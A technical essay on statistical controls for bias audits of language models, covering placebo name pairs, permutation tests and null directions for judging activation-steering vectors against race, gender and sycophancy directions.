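The idea of comparing a direction with a null version is at least ten years old. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in word embeddings. They took ten pairs of words, such as she–he and woman–man, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and computed the main axes along which the differences vary. The first axis accounted for most of the variation, which suggested that the pairs share a single gender direction.

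Even with ten meaningless vectors, the first axis will explain more of the variance than the second. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with ten random 300-dimensional vectors, averaged over 1,000 draws, and found that the variance explained declined much more gradually from one axis to the next. The comparison shows that the gender pairs have something in common. Because the random vectors weren't differences between real words, it can't show how much any ten pairs of real words would have in common.

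Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, tested random pairs from the 100,000 most frequent words and found no dominant axis. Pairs of one gendered word and one random word, such as chair–woman, did produce a dominant axis, though a weaker one. So a dominant axis doesn't require pairs that differ only in gender.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) found a related problem in a test with shuffled gender pairs. The first axis usually explained less of the variation after shuffling, but in exceptional cases it explained more.

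An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) later made the same comparison in language models in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They derived a gender direction from nine word pairs in each of four models. The first axis explained 32–42% of the variation. For ten random word pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, the variation explained again declined more gradually from one axis to the next. They then tested the direction on first names, which were not in the word pairs. In Llama, a simple classifier given only each name's score along the gender direction predicted the name's usual gender with 75% accuracy, compared with 47% for a random direction.

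None of these controls is a within-group placebo. Two random words, such as "chair" and "senate", differ in almost every respect, and their differences vary from pair to pair, so there is little reason to expect the differences to align. Two women's names are a harder test because they are alike in most of the ways that a woman's name and a man's name are alike.

### Control pairs that undid a measure

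Results from control pairs can also count against the original claim. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, examined two popular tests of stereotyping in models that fill in a missing word. These tests measure a model's output probabilities, not its activations, but the same reasoning applies.

One of the tests, StereoSet, offers the model a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical word for the same gap, for example "soft" and "determined" in a sentence that compares girls with boys. The score for each sentence is

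ss = log p(stereotypical word) − log p(anti-stereotypical word)

and the test calls a model biased if the score is positive in more than 50% of sentences. But a model might prefer "soft" simply because it is a more common word. To find out, Pikuliak and colleagues kept both words and swapped the groups, so that the sentence now said that boys were softer or more determined than girls. They made the gender swaps by hand. For the race set, which is really about nationalities, and for professions, they substituted ten randomly chosen alternatives in each sentence. They also wrote a new set of sentences in Slovak.

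| Set | Positive scores, original group | Positive scores, control group | Stereotypical results with an even higher control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 71% | 64% | 39% |
| Race (nationality) | 61% | 58% | 43% |
| Profession | 64% | 58% | 30% |
| Gender, Slovak | 81% | 78% | 47% |

The English results are for RoBERTa-base and the Slovak ones for SlovakBERT. The models are also biased against the control groups by StereoSet's standard. The original and control scores correlate at 0.88 or more, so most of what the test measures has little to do with the group in the sentence. Word frequency explains part of the scores, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.41 in the English sets.

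A smaller effect remains after accounting for the control. In the English gender set, the average score is 0.84 for the original group and 0.66 for the control group. If the logarithms are natural, the model typically finds the stereotypical word 2.3 times as likely as the alternative for the original group and 1.9 times as likely for the control group. Pikuliak and colleagues propose using the difference between the two scores as the measure of bias. This difference is positive in all three English sets, though not significantly so in Slovak. The controls therefore discredit the original measure but do not show that the models are unbiased.

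The StereoSet control pairs change the group in a sentence and keep the rest of the wording, unlike a within-group placebo, which swaps names from the same group, such as Emily and Greg. The control pairs can reveal a preference for certain words, but the swap can also bring in a stereotype about the new group. Pikuliak and colleagues mention the risk that the same stereotype still applies when a sentence about Ethiopia becomes one about Sudan.

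The other test, CrowS-Pairs, compares sentences such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". Here, the control pairs keep women and men but change the claim, for instance from driving to cooking. This resembles a placebo test with an altered outcome. The scores of original and control pairs again correlated, with coefficients between 0.52 and 0.89. The evidence is weaker than for StereoSet because two of the control sets had only 65 and 66 examples and wide confidence intervals.

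*MBBQ* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024), a test of stereotypes in four languages, does use strict same-group pairs. Each question concerns two people, such as an older and a younger one. In half of the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say that it is unknown. The control version replaces the two people with two popular first names of the same gender. This removes the stereotype, so the control measures whether a model can do the task.

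Without the control, some errors could be mistaken for prejudice. A model called Aya answered only 18% of the unanswerable control questions correctly, because it strongly tended to pick one of the two people instead of answering "unknown". It did no better on the unanswerable English questions with stereotypes, but its stereotypical answers outnumbered its anti-stereotypical ones by only 3.6% of the questions. This bias was statistically significant, though most of Aya's errors came from its tendency to pick a person. Neplenbroek and colleagues dropped two other models from the bias analysis because those models scored at or below chance on the control.

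### Rewording as a baseline

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases rather than names as a baseline for the effect of changing a person's gender. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of 919 medical cases, and paraphrasing one sentence instead changed it in 14.1%. The difference is about seven cases and is not statistically significant.

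Their explanation is that every edit to a text is a *compound treatment* that changes both the intended attribute and the wording. The paraphrase changes only the wording, so they liken it to a placebo. Larger edits tend to cause larger changes, so in their main method a language model writes a paraphrase that alters about the same share of tokens as the original edit.

MedPerturb, an earlier study of medical advice, had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. With this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. With the same baseline, Yang and colleagues still found clear gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

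Equal flip rates don't prove that gender and wording have the same effect. Paraphrases might change answers in either direction while a gender swap consistently changes them in one, and a flip rate would not distinguish the two. It also misses a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, since the answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that comparing probabilities case by case detects far more than comparing flip rates, and they use a regression to find the direction of an effect. For the loan experiment, that would mean reporting how far and in which direction each placebo moves the probability of approval, as well as how many decisions it flips.

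Paraphrases have a drawback in experiments on names because they don't change the name. A model might be insensitive to rewording but still react strongly to any change of name. Within-group pairs make a change in the same place as the main comparison, and usually of a similar size.

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tests ColBERTv2, a search model that turns each token into a vector and scores a document by how well its vectors match those of the query. Kong changed the names in professional profiles and used queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?". The matches for function words like "who" and "is" shifted 1.44 times as much as the matches for the content words, "experienced" and the profession. Much of that gap is due to "experienced", whose match shifted little. Compared with the profession alone, the ratio is only 1.14.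 A reader might still take the pattern as a signature of bias.

In a smaller set of tests, however, name changes gave a ratio of 1.39, changes to numbers gave 1.40 or 1.61 depending on the template, and invented strings gave 1.59. The pattern therefore appears not to be specific to names, although the uncertainty is large with five substitutions per condition. The size of the effect varied more than the ratios. On average, name changes moved the overall score by 11.4% and invented strings by 13.7%, but changes to numbers moved it by only 1.5%.

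## How large a difference do names make on their own?

Whether a placebo vector much shorter than the race vector is reassuring depends on how long each vector would be if names had quirks but race had no effect. A short calculation gives those lengths and shows that two reasonable ways of pairing names within a group produce placebo vectors that differ in length by a factor of 14.

### Fifteen names, not 1,500

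Treat the activation for loan file i with name j from group g as a sum of four vectors:

h = m_g + a_j + c_i + e_ij

Here m_g is the average for the group, a_j is how name j differs from that average, and c_i is the contribution of loan file i. The noise term, e_ij, is the part of a name's effect that is specific to one file. It isn't random variation between runs, because a language model computes practically the same activation every time it reads the same prompt.

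Write δ for the difference between the two group means, which is what the researcher hopes to find, τ² for the average squared length of a_j, and σ² for that of e_ij. Subtracting paired prompts removes c_i. Averaging over N pairs, with K names per group that each appear equally often, leaves δ plus the average quirk of the K Black-associated names, minus the average quirk of the K White-associated names, plus some noise. Averaging K independent quirks divides their variance by K, and the variances of the two groups add up. So the squared length of the difference vector v is, on average,

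‖v‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2τ²/K + 2σ²/N

In units where τ² = 1, a typical name is at a distance of 1 from its group's average. With 15 names per group and no race effect, the name term is 2/15 ≈ 0.133, so the vector has a length of about √0.133 ≈ 0.37. Even with σ² = 1, noise adds only 0.0013 to the squared length over 1,500 pairs.

Treating the 1,500 pairs as 1,500 independent draws of names would give √(2/1,500) ≈ 0.037, which is ten times too small because each name appears in 100 files. Halving the 0.37 would require 60 names per group.

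In Gemma, the race vector is about 1% as long as a single activation. Names alone would produce a vector of that length if a typical name moved the activation about 2.7% away from its group's average. Tripathy and Buckmann report that paired activations point in almost the same direction, but names alone could still explain the vector, because two activations that differ by the effects of two such names would have a cosine similarity of about 0.999, where 1 means identical directions.

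### Two placebos from the same names

The simplest way to build a placebo vector from the fifteen White-associated names is to draw two at random for each loan file and subtract the second activation from the first. Emily minus Greg in one file offsets Greg minus Emily in another, so the names' quirks tend to cancel. The expected squared length is 2τ²/N, plus the same noise term as before. With 1,500 pairs, the names contribute a length of 0.037, which is a tenth of what they contribute to the race vector, and this ratio doesn't depend on how large the quirks are.

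Alternatively, the researcher can split the list once, so that seven names always come first and the other eight always come second. The quirks no longer cancel between files, and the expected squared length is

τ²(1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.268

which gives a length of about 0.52. This is longer than 0.37 because each side averages over fewer names. To compare it with a vector built from 15 names against 15, the researcher has to multiply it by √(0.133/0.268) ≈ 0.71.

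Putting each pair in alphabetical order is an intermediate case. Names near the start of the alphabet nearly always come first and names near the end nearly always come second, so their individual effects remain, while the effects of names in the middle mostly cancel out.

| Vector, if race has no effect | Squared length from names | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Race vector, 15 names against 15 | 2/15 | 0.37 |
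| Within-group pairs in random order | 2/1,500 | 0.037 |
| Within-group pairs in alphabetical order, all pairs equally often | 0.102 | 0.32 |
| Fixed split, 7 names against 8 | 1/7 + 1/8 | 0.52 |

The interpretation of Tripathy and Buckmann's placebo therefore depends on how they ordered the names, which they don't report. If they used a fixed split, a race vector made only of name quirks should have been shorter than the placebo vectors. They found that it was much longer, which would be strong evidence against token variation. If they used a random order, the placebo vectors would have been much shorter whether or not the race vector reflected only name quirks. Unless they rescaled the vectors, the placebo's pushes would have been weaker by the same factor. Their normalised measure ρ doesn't remove this difference, because it divides both vectors by nearly the same number.

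Anyone with the code could test whether the placebo was randomly ordered or came from a fixed split by rebuilding it from 150 pairs instead of 1,500. Its length would roughly triple if the order was random and barely change if the split was fixed.

### Subtracting the names

Swapping the two names in a pair can change the length of the average difference, but it doesn't change the average distance between paired names, because the distance from Emily to Greg is the same in both directions. If race has no effect, two names are typically √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, whether or not they come from the same group. A race difference of length 1 would raise the typical distance between names from different groups to √3 ≈ 1.73, which is only 22% more, but it would nearly triple the length of the average difference, from 0.37 to 1.06. Comparing individual distances therefore avoids the ordering problem but makes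 the race difference harder to see.

Squared distances allow the researcher to subtract the names exactly, at least on average. A between-group squared distance contains ‖δ‖² plus one helping of name variance from each group. A within-group squared distance contains two helpings from the same group. So

‖δ‖² = (average between groups) − ½ (average within Black-associated + average within White-associated)

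In the toy table from the beginning, the nine squared distances between a Black-associated and a White-associated name average 14. The three among Lakisha, Jamal and Keisha average 8, and the three among Emily, Greg and Anne average 4. The estimate of ‖δ‖² is therefore 14 − ½(8 + 4) = 8, or a length of 2.8. The difference vector (3, 1) has a squared length of 10, or a length of 3.2, so the quirks of the six names account for a fifth of its squared length. With real activations, every name should appear in the same loan files, so that the files' effects cancel within groups as well as between them.

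Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains that noise makes the estimated distance between two patterns positive even when the true distance is zero. This complicates comparisons between brain regions with different amounts of noise. Layers of a language model are hard to compare for a similar reason, because the effects of individual names may grow with depth.

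The usual remedy in neuroscience is a *cross-validated distance*. The researcher splits the data into independent halves A and B, computes the difference between conditions x and y in each half, and multiplies the two differences coordinate by coordinate:

(x_A − y_A) · (x_B − y_B)

*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) points out that the bias came from multiplying noise by itself. Multiplying the difference between conditions in one half of the data by the same difference in an independent half avoids this. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that this product equals the average squared distance between conditions minus the average squared distance within them, with each distance measured from one half to the other. They also add the between-condition distances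 inside each half, which makes the estimate less variable. If the true distance is zero, the estimates scatter symmetrically around zero, so some are negative.

For the loan experiment, the halves must contain different names. Splitting the loan files but using all thirty names in both halves would multiply each name's individual effect by itself, and the 2τ²/K term would remain.

Subtraction works less well for measures of direction. Caplette and Lippé note that it cannot fully remove the bias from the correlation between two patterns, which is the patterns' cosine similarity after centring. Researchers who want to subtract the effect of names from a comparison of activations are therefore better off using squared distances than cosines.

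The *energy distance* is a related measure that uses plain distances instead of squared ones. It is twice the average distance between the groups, minus the average distance within each group. In the full population, it is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions, whereas the squared version is zero whenever their averages are equal. If the Black-associated names had the same average activation as the White-associated names but were more scattered, the energy distance would be positive and ‖δ‖² would be zero. The squared version is the relevant one for a difference vector, which contains only the difference in averages.

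A consistent difference between the lists, such as rarity, is part of δ, so none of these subtractions removes it.

### Treating names as a sample

Psychologists call this confusion between 15 names and 1,500 pairs the *stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which applies the idea to tests of language models, traces it to Clark (1973). Clark was concerned about language experiments that treated a handful of words as if they were the whole language. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine a brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". A researcher who concluded that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs would be making a claim about words nobody tested.

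Suppose race has no effect, the effects of individual names vary as much as the noise, and a researcher compares approval probabilities over the 1,500 pairs with an ordinary paired test. The test's formula gives a variance of 4/1,500 ≈ 0.0027 for the average difference, but the real variance is 2/15 + 2/1,500 ≈ 0.135. The standard error is then about seven times too small, and the researcher will find a significant race effect about 78% of the time instead of 5%.

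Published simulations also found large errors. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports false-positive rates at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Westfall and colleagues found rates of up to 65% in simulated brain-imaging studies when the intended rate was 5%.

They also reanalysed real recordings from 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and 3 geometric shapes. The standard analysis put the amygdala's stronger response to faces at 26 standard errors from zero. Allowing for differences between individual faces and shapes reduced this to 2.8, and reduced a smaller difference in response between angry and fearful faces from 3.3 to 0.7. Using more stimuli mostly avoided the problem. The correction lowered the average result by 4% in a task that drew on more than 7,000 arithmetic problems, and by 45% in one that gave nearly everyone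 the same six items.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) discusses experiments that show participants photographs of particular Black and White people. It recommends a *mixed model*, which estimates the group difference and how much participants and photographs each vary. In the loan experiment, loan files take the place of participants, and names that of photographs.

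Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using one stimulus per category not only limits generalisation to new stimuli but also confounds the category with the stimulus. The effective sample size is then 1, however many people take part. Their hypothetical example is an experiment that tests whether people with longer first names seem more intelligent by attributing an essay to either Fred or Mirajoul. They also describe conflicting studies on whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults, most of which used a single child and a single adult. When Wells and others filmed 14 witnesses in each of three age groups, credibility varied far more within the groups than between them, so the earlier results had depended on which child the researchers filmed.

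They suggest naming the stimuli when reporting a result. "The direction from Emily, Greg and thirteen others to Lakisha, Jamal and thirteen others" is clumsy, but it reminds readers that there were only thirty names.

Hand-picked names are not a random sample. The research blog Data Colada criticises earlier advice for asking for many stimuli while paying little attention to how researchers choose them. Westfall and colleagues use "random" more loosely, to mean that other stimuli would have served just as well. That is enough to justify the 2τ²/K term, but the blog's criticism still applies, because a longer list of names shrinks that term but doesn't address how rare the names are. Similarly, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) finds that adding test items doesn't make up for using a single prompt wording.

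### Relabelling whole names

A *permutation test* applies this reasoning without an estimate of τ². The researcher averages each name's activation over the same loan files, which leaves 30 vectors, then randomly reassigns the names to two groups of 15, ignoring race, and recomputes the difference vector. Repeating the reassignment many times shows how long the vector tends to be when the groups are arbitrary. The p-value is the share of groupings, including the real one, that give a vector at least as long as the real grouping's vector.

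When building the null vectors, all of a name's files must move together. Flipping the sign of each file's difference independently, as in some sign-randomised steering vectors, would again treat the 1,500 pairs as 1,500 independent draws and make the null vectors about ten times too short.

The six names in the toy table can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. The real split gives the longest vector, at 3.2, and swapping Jamal and Anne gives the next longest, at 2.5. The p-value is still 1/10, the lowest possible with six names. With 30 names there are more than 77 million splits, and a random sample of a few thousand is enough.

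The test is exact if the names are *exchangeable* when race has no effect, meaning that swapping labels between names would not change the probability of any result. Exchangeability would fail if the researcher had chosen the two lists by different rules or used different loan files for them. It would also fail if one list were more varied than the other, although equal group sizes reduce the resulting error. A low p-value therefore shows only that the lists differ.

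Women's and men's names probably produce different activations, so if each list contains eight women's names and seven men's, the researcher should swap names only with others of the same gender. Otherwise many null vectors will contain a gender difference, and the test will be less likely to detect a difference due to race.

A placebo built from mixed groups can still contain some of the attribute difference. If one group of 15 has nine Black-associated names and the other has six, the vector between them contains a fifth of the race difference. Splitting a single list avoids this. There are 6,435 ways to divide 15 names into groups of 7 and 8, and comparing them shows how much the placebo depends on the choice of split. If the list has eight women and seven men, one of those splits separates them perfectly and produces a gender vector.

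The 6,435 vectors still come from only 15 names, so they are far from independent. The factor of 0.71 also applies, unless the researcher rebuilds the race vector from seven names of one group and eight of the other. The rebuilt vector is better for steering because it removes one reason for the vectors to differ in length.

Flip rates take more computing than lengths because the model has to run again with every new vector. The extra computing is modest in Tripathy and Buckmann's setting. Testing 199 regroupings on the 32 approved files, at one layer and one strength, takes about 6,400 runs that each produce a single letter. The p-value could then be as low as 1/200.

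### Shuffling groups in hiring decisions

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, used a similar test on models' decisions. They wrote profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and submitted each one under six names that combined three ethnic groups (White, Black and Hispanic) with two genders. Four models made 7,909 decisions and gave each profile a score. The analysis describes a score as

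X = μ + α_s + β_g + ε

where μ is the overall average, α_s is the strength of profile s, β_g is the effect of group g, and ε is the variation between repeated calls. If all the groups have the same effect, the six scores for a profile are exchangeable. The researchers therefore shuffled the six group labels within each profile, 10,000 times, and compared the results with the real labels.

The test only works with a statistic that shuffling the labels can change. The gap between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores is the same whatever the labels, so its p-value would always be 1. The test therefore used the gap between the highest and lowest group averages.

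An earlier draft contained a mistake similar to comparing a 7–8 split with 15 names against 15. It divided the range of six scores by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, got about 2.4, and treated this as evidence of substantial disparity. But six random draws spread more widely than two, so with normally distributed noise the ratio would be 2.25 even if there were no group effect.

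Scores differed significantly between name groups in four of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt style, after correction for multiple testing. All four were in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in each, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

Names could explain this pattern. The equation has no term for an individual name, and the benchmark has only five names per group. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't separate name effects from group effects. The test shuffles labels profile by profile, which treats the 24 hiring profiles as 24 independent draws of names. With only five names, differences between individual names would make a group's average vary about √(24/5) ≈ 2.2 times as much as it would with 24 independent draws.

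Two further checks leave the question open. In the first, white men's names also came last, on average, in twelve profiles added later, but those profiles used the same names. In the second, the researchers left out each of the 30 first names in turn, which changed the average gap among the six scores by at most 3.3 points. But this check used the original twelve profiles, where none of the four results was significant, and it measured the gap that shuffling cannot change.

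Shuffling the group labels across whole names would be a more direct check. Two groups of five names allow 252 assignments, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252 ≈ 0.008. The test would reach that value only if every name in one group scored above every name in the other.

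## What should a steering vector be compared with?

To compare vectors by steering, the researcher has to choose a null direction and a steering strength. Either choice can make an ordinary vector look special.

### Five kinds of null direction

The simplest null direction is a random one. If a computer draws every coordinate from the same bell curve, the vector is equally likely to point anywhere and has nothing to do with names or loans. In 4,096 dimensions, it is also almost perpendicular to any given vector, with a cosine of typically about ±1/√4,096, or ±0.016.

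Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most, so a push in a uniformly random direction mostly moves them in ways that real prompts rarely do. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) therefore draws random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a preregistered audit of steering, picks random directions among the eight main axes along which activations vary.

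These vectors still don't use the paired prompts. A *sign-randomised* direction is the average of the real differences d₁ to d_N after independently reversing the sign of each with probability 1/2. Reversing the sign is the same as swapping the labels of the two prompts, so some papers call this label shuffling. The within-group placebo changes the prompts instead of the signs.

| Null direction | Formula, before setting the length | Keeps | Removes |
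|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | z, drawn from N(0, I) | Nothing | Everything about the model and the prompts |
| Covariance-matched | z, drawn from N(0, C), where C is the covariance of the activations | How much activations vary in each direction | The pairs |
| Main subspace | U a, where the columns of U are the top k axes and a is drawn from N(0, I) | The axes along which activations vary most | The pairs |
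| Sign-randomised | (1/N) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 by coin toss | The pairs and the averaging | The consistent order within pairs |
| Within-group placebo | (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢᵃ) − h(xᵢᵇ)], where both names in file i come from one group | The loan files, the change of name and the averaging | The difference in race |

If the real vector has a larger effect than isotropic vectors, that shows only that it does more than an arbitrary perturbation. Having a larger effect than a placebo is closer to the evidence needed for a claim about race, because the placebo is also built from names by the same method.

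### How hard to push

If a placebo vector is a tenth as long as the race vector and isn't rescaled, then at α = 40 it shifts the activations only as far as the race vector would at α = 4. That is less than the shift at the weakest setting Tripathy and Buckmann tried, α = 5.

An *unscaled* placebo tests whether differences between names from one group are large enough, at their natural size, to produce the same flips as the race vector when multiplied by the same α. This is useful, but it tests length and direction together. To test direction alone, the researcher can use a *length-matched* placebo, multiplying the placebo's α by the length of the race vector divided by the length of the placebo. If the race vector produces more flips than the unscaled placebo but not more than the length-matched one, the difference may be due to its greater length.

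In the toy example, the race vector is (3, 1), and the placebo that separates Emily from Greg and Anne is (1.5, 1.5). Adding the race vector raises Emily's score from 4 to 14, past the boundary of 13, while adding the placebo raises it to 10. Scaling the placebo to the length of the race vector raises her score to 12.9 instead, so most of the difference between the two vectors' effects came from their lengths.

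Rescaling also magnifies any noise in the placebo. If the names within pairs are in random order and file-specific noise varies as much as the names do, that noise makes up half of the placebo's squared length. With a fixed split of the names and 1,500 pairs, it makes up only about 0.5%.

Values of α from different papers are hard to compare because vectors and activations differ in length. Wu and colleagues avoid this by giving each direction a length of 1 and adding a fixed fraction of the activation's own length:

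h′ = h + c‖h‖ v/‖v‖

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) similarly reports the length of each push divided by the average length of an activation at that layer.

A steering vector can also be compared with the difference in activation that occurs naturally between two kinds of prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The successful vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activation between prompts with scrambled examples of the task and prompts with correct ones. Vectors about as long as that typical change had very little effect. In the loan experiment, α is already a multiple of a natural difference, so α = 40 means forty times the average difference in activation between the two groups of names.

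Even vectors of equal length can deliver different doses, because adding a vector can both turn an activation and stretch it. If the activation has length 10, a perpendicular push of length 4 turns it by about 22 degrees, while a parallel push of length 4 stretches it to 14 without turning it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether direction or length matters for concepts such as sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length were near chance. Length did matter for fluency under strong steering, but how far a vector turns the activation is probably the part of the dose that matters most for the concept being steered.

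### Matching the change in output

The later layers of a model are also more sensitive to some directions than to others. A length-matched random vector might lose to the race vector only because the model barely responds to it. Luo and colleagues therefore match vectors by how much they change the model's output probabilities. Their measure is the *KL divergence*,

KL = Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, p(w) is its probability before the push, and q(w) is its probability afterwards. Identical probabilities give 0. With only two options, a fall from 60% to 38% for one of them gives about 0.1.

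Luo and colleagues used roughly that dose. They computed the divergence on neutral prompts, averaged over 16 tokens, and adjusted the strength of each vector until the average was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour of interest.

A short calculation gives their reason for preferring KL to length. For a small push c·v, the divergence κ is approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a push in each direction. The change in a behaviour score s is approximately c(v·∇s), where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the first expression for c and substituting it into the second gives

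change in score ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Doubling v doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the length of v no longer matters. At a fixed κ, a vector does well only if it changes the score a lot relative to how much it disturbs the output overall. If vᵀFv is 100 times smaller for a random vector than for a race vector of the same length, the random vector has to be ten times longer for a fair comparison.

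The KL divergence must be matched on neutral prompts. In the loan experiment the model can answer only A or B, so matching it on the loan prompts would force every vector to shift the approval probability by about the same amount, leaving little to compare. However, the match holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens, so two vectors that change the model's output equally on neutral text may still differ in how much they change it on loan files.

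Raj shows that the choice of dose matters in practice. Raj tested seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever they say), in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each of 109 steering settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 null directions of each kind. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors barely raised it. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of random vectors at 96% of the settings when they were length-matched, but at only 84% when they were KL-matched.

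### 960 null directions in one model

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy on 128 items, applying it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The vector raised the log-odds of the truthful answer over the sycophantic one by 4.23, which multiplies the odds by about 69. They then steered with 320 isotropic vectors, 320 vectors from the main subspace and 320 sign-randomised vectors, all at the same KL divergence.

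| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Vectors that matched or beat 4.23 | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

The isotropic vectors had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. This is surprisingly high, because a random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so their effects would average zero if they were proportional to the steering vector. Disruption of almost any kind probably raises this score. A researcher who compared the real vector only with no steering would have credited it with this part of the effect too.

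However, disruption can't explain most of the real effect. When Luo and colleagues reversed the vector, the score fell by 3.90, whereas a purely disruptive vector would have raised the score whether or not it was reversed.

The preregistered threshold was p < 0.01. Each family's p-value is (n + 1)/321, where n is the number of its 320 null vectors that do at least as well as the real one. Holm's method, which corrects for testing three families, multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. It then raises any adjusted p-value that is lower than the previous one to match it. An n of 0 therefore gives an adjusted p-value of 3/321 ≈ 0.0093, and an n of 4 gives 5/321 ≈ 0.0156. An initial run with 100 null vectors per family could not have passed, since its lowest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101 ≈ 0.03.

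The real vector beat the isotropic and subspace vectors but narrowly failed against the sign-randomised ones. Four of the sign-randomised vectors did better than the real vector, which would have passed if only two had.

The audit also required the real vector to avoid large harm on individual items, measured by the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. That effect was −1.50, and the real vector failed this requirement against all three families. Luo and colleagues don't know how often a good vector would pass it, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence against it.

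### Why coin tosses leave the attribute in

The four sign-randomised vectors that outperformed the real steering vector were meant to be controls, but they were close copies of it, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80.

In the toy table, for example, the three differences are (4, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0), and their average is (3, 1). Reversing the sign of only the first gives an average of (0.33, 0.33), which has a cosine of 0.89 with (3, 1). Reversing only the second gives a cosine of 0.87, and reversing only the third gives 0.89. The other four sign combinations give the opposites of these four averages. Every sign-randomised vector therefore points nearly along the race vector or nearly opposite to it. This is partly because the vectors have only two dimensions, but the same thing can happen in thousands of dimensions if the pairs' differences point in similar directions.

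Luo and colleagues derive a statistic that predicts how strong this alignment will be. Let u be the real vector scaled to length 1. The sign-randomised vector's component along u is

(1/N) Σ εᵢ(dᵢ·u)

which averages zero and has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·u)/√N, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The whole vector has a length of about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√N, because the coin tosses cancel the cross terms on average. A cosine is the component divided by the length, so the √N cancels:

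standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Using more pairs shrinks the sign-randomised vector and its component along u by the same factor. Once the researcher scales the vector back up, it is as well aligned with u as a vector made from fewer pairs.

A is 1 if all the differences lie along one line, and close to 0 if they point in mostly unrelated directions. In the toy table it is √(31.4/34) ≈ 0.96. In the sycophancy experiment it was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of the cosines, which was 0.58. The cosines were spread almost evenly from −1 to 1. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, using only Qwen models, and found standard deviations between 0.44 and 0.92. Computing A requires only the stored activations.

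Names would behave similarly. In the earlier example with a race difference of length 1, the average difference had a length of 1.06 and a typical single pair was 1.73 apart. A is at least the ratio of these lengths, which is 0.61. Relabelling whole names, as in the permutation test, also preserves some alignment. When one group gets nine Black-associated names and the other gets six, the vector between the groups keeps only a fifth of the race difference. But most of the variation between individual names also averages out, so the vector's cosine with the race vector is still about 0.5.

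### A valid test with little power

None of this invalidates the p-value of 0.0156. A sign-randomisation test assumes that if the attribute has no effect, the order within each pair is arbitrary. The real vector would then be another draw from the sign-randomised family and would fall in the top 1% only 1% of the time, whatever the cosines are.

The alignment makes a real effect harder to detect. The test is weakest when every pair differs by exactly the same vector, as it would if race were the only difference and always had the same effect. Every sign-randomised vector then points either in the same direction as the race vector or in the opposite direction. After rescaling, about half of them are identical to the race vector, so the p-value is about 0.5 however strongly race affects the decision.

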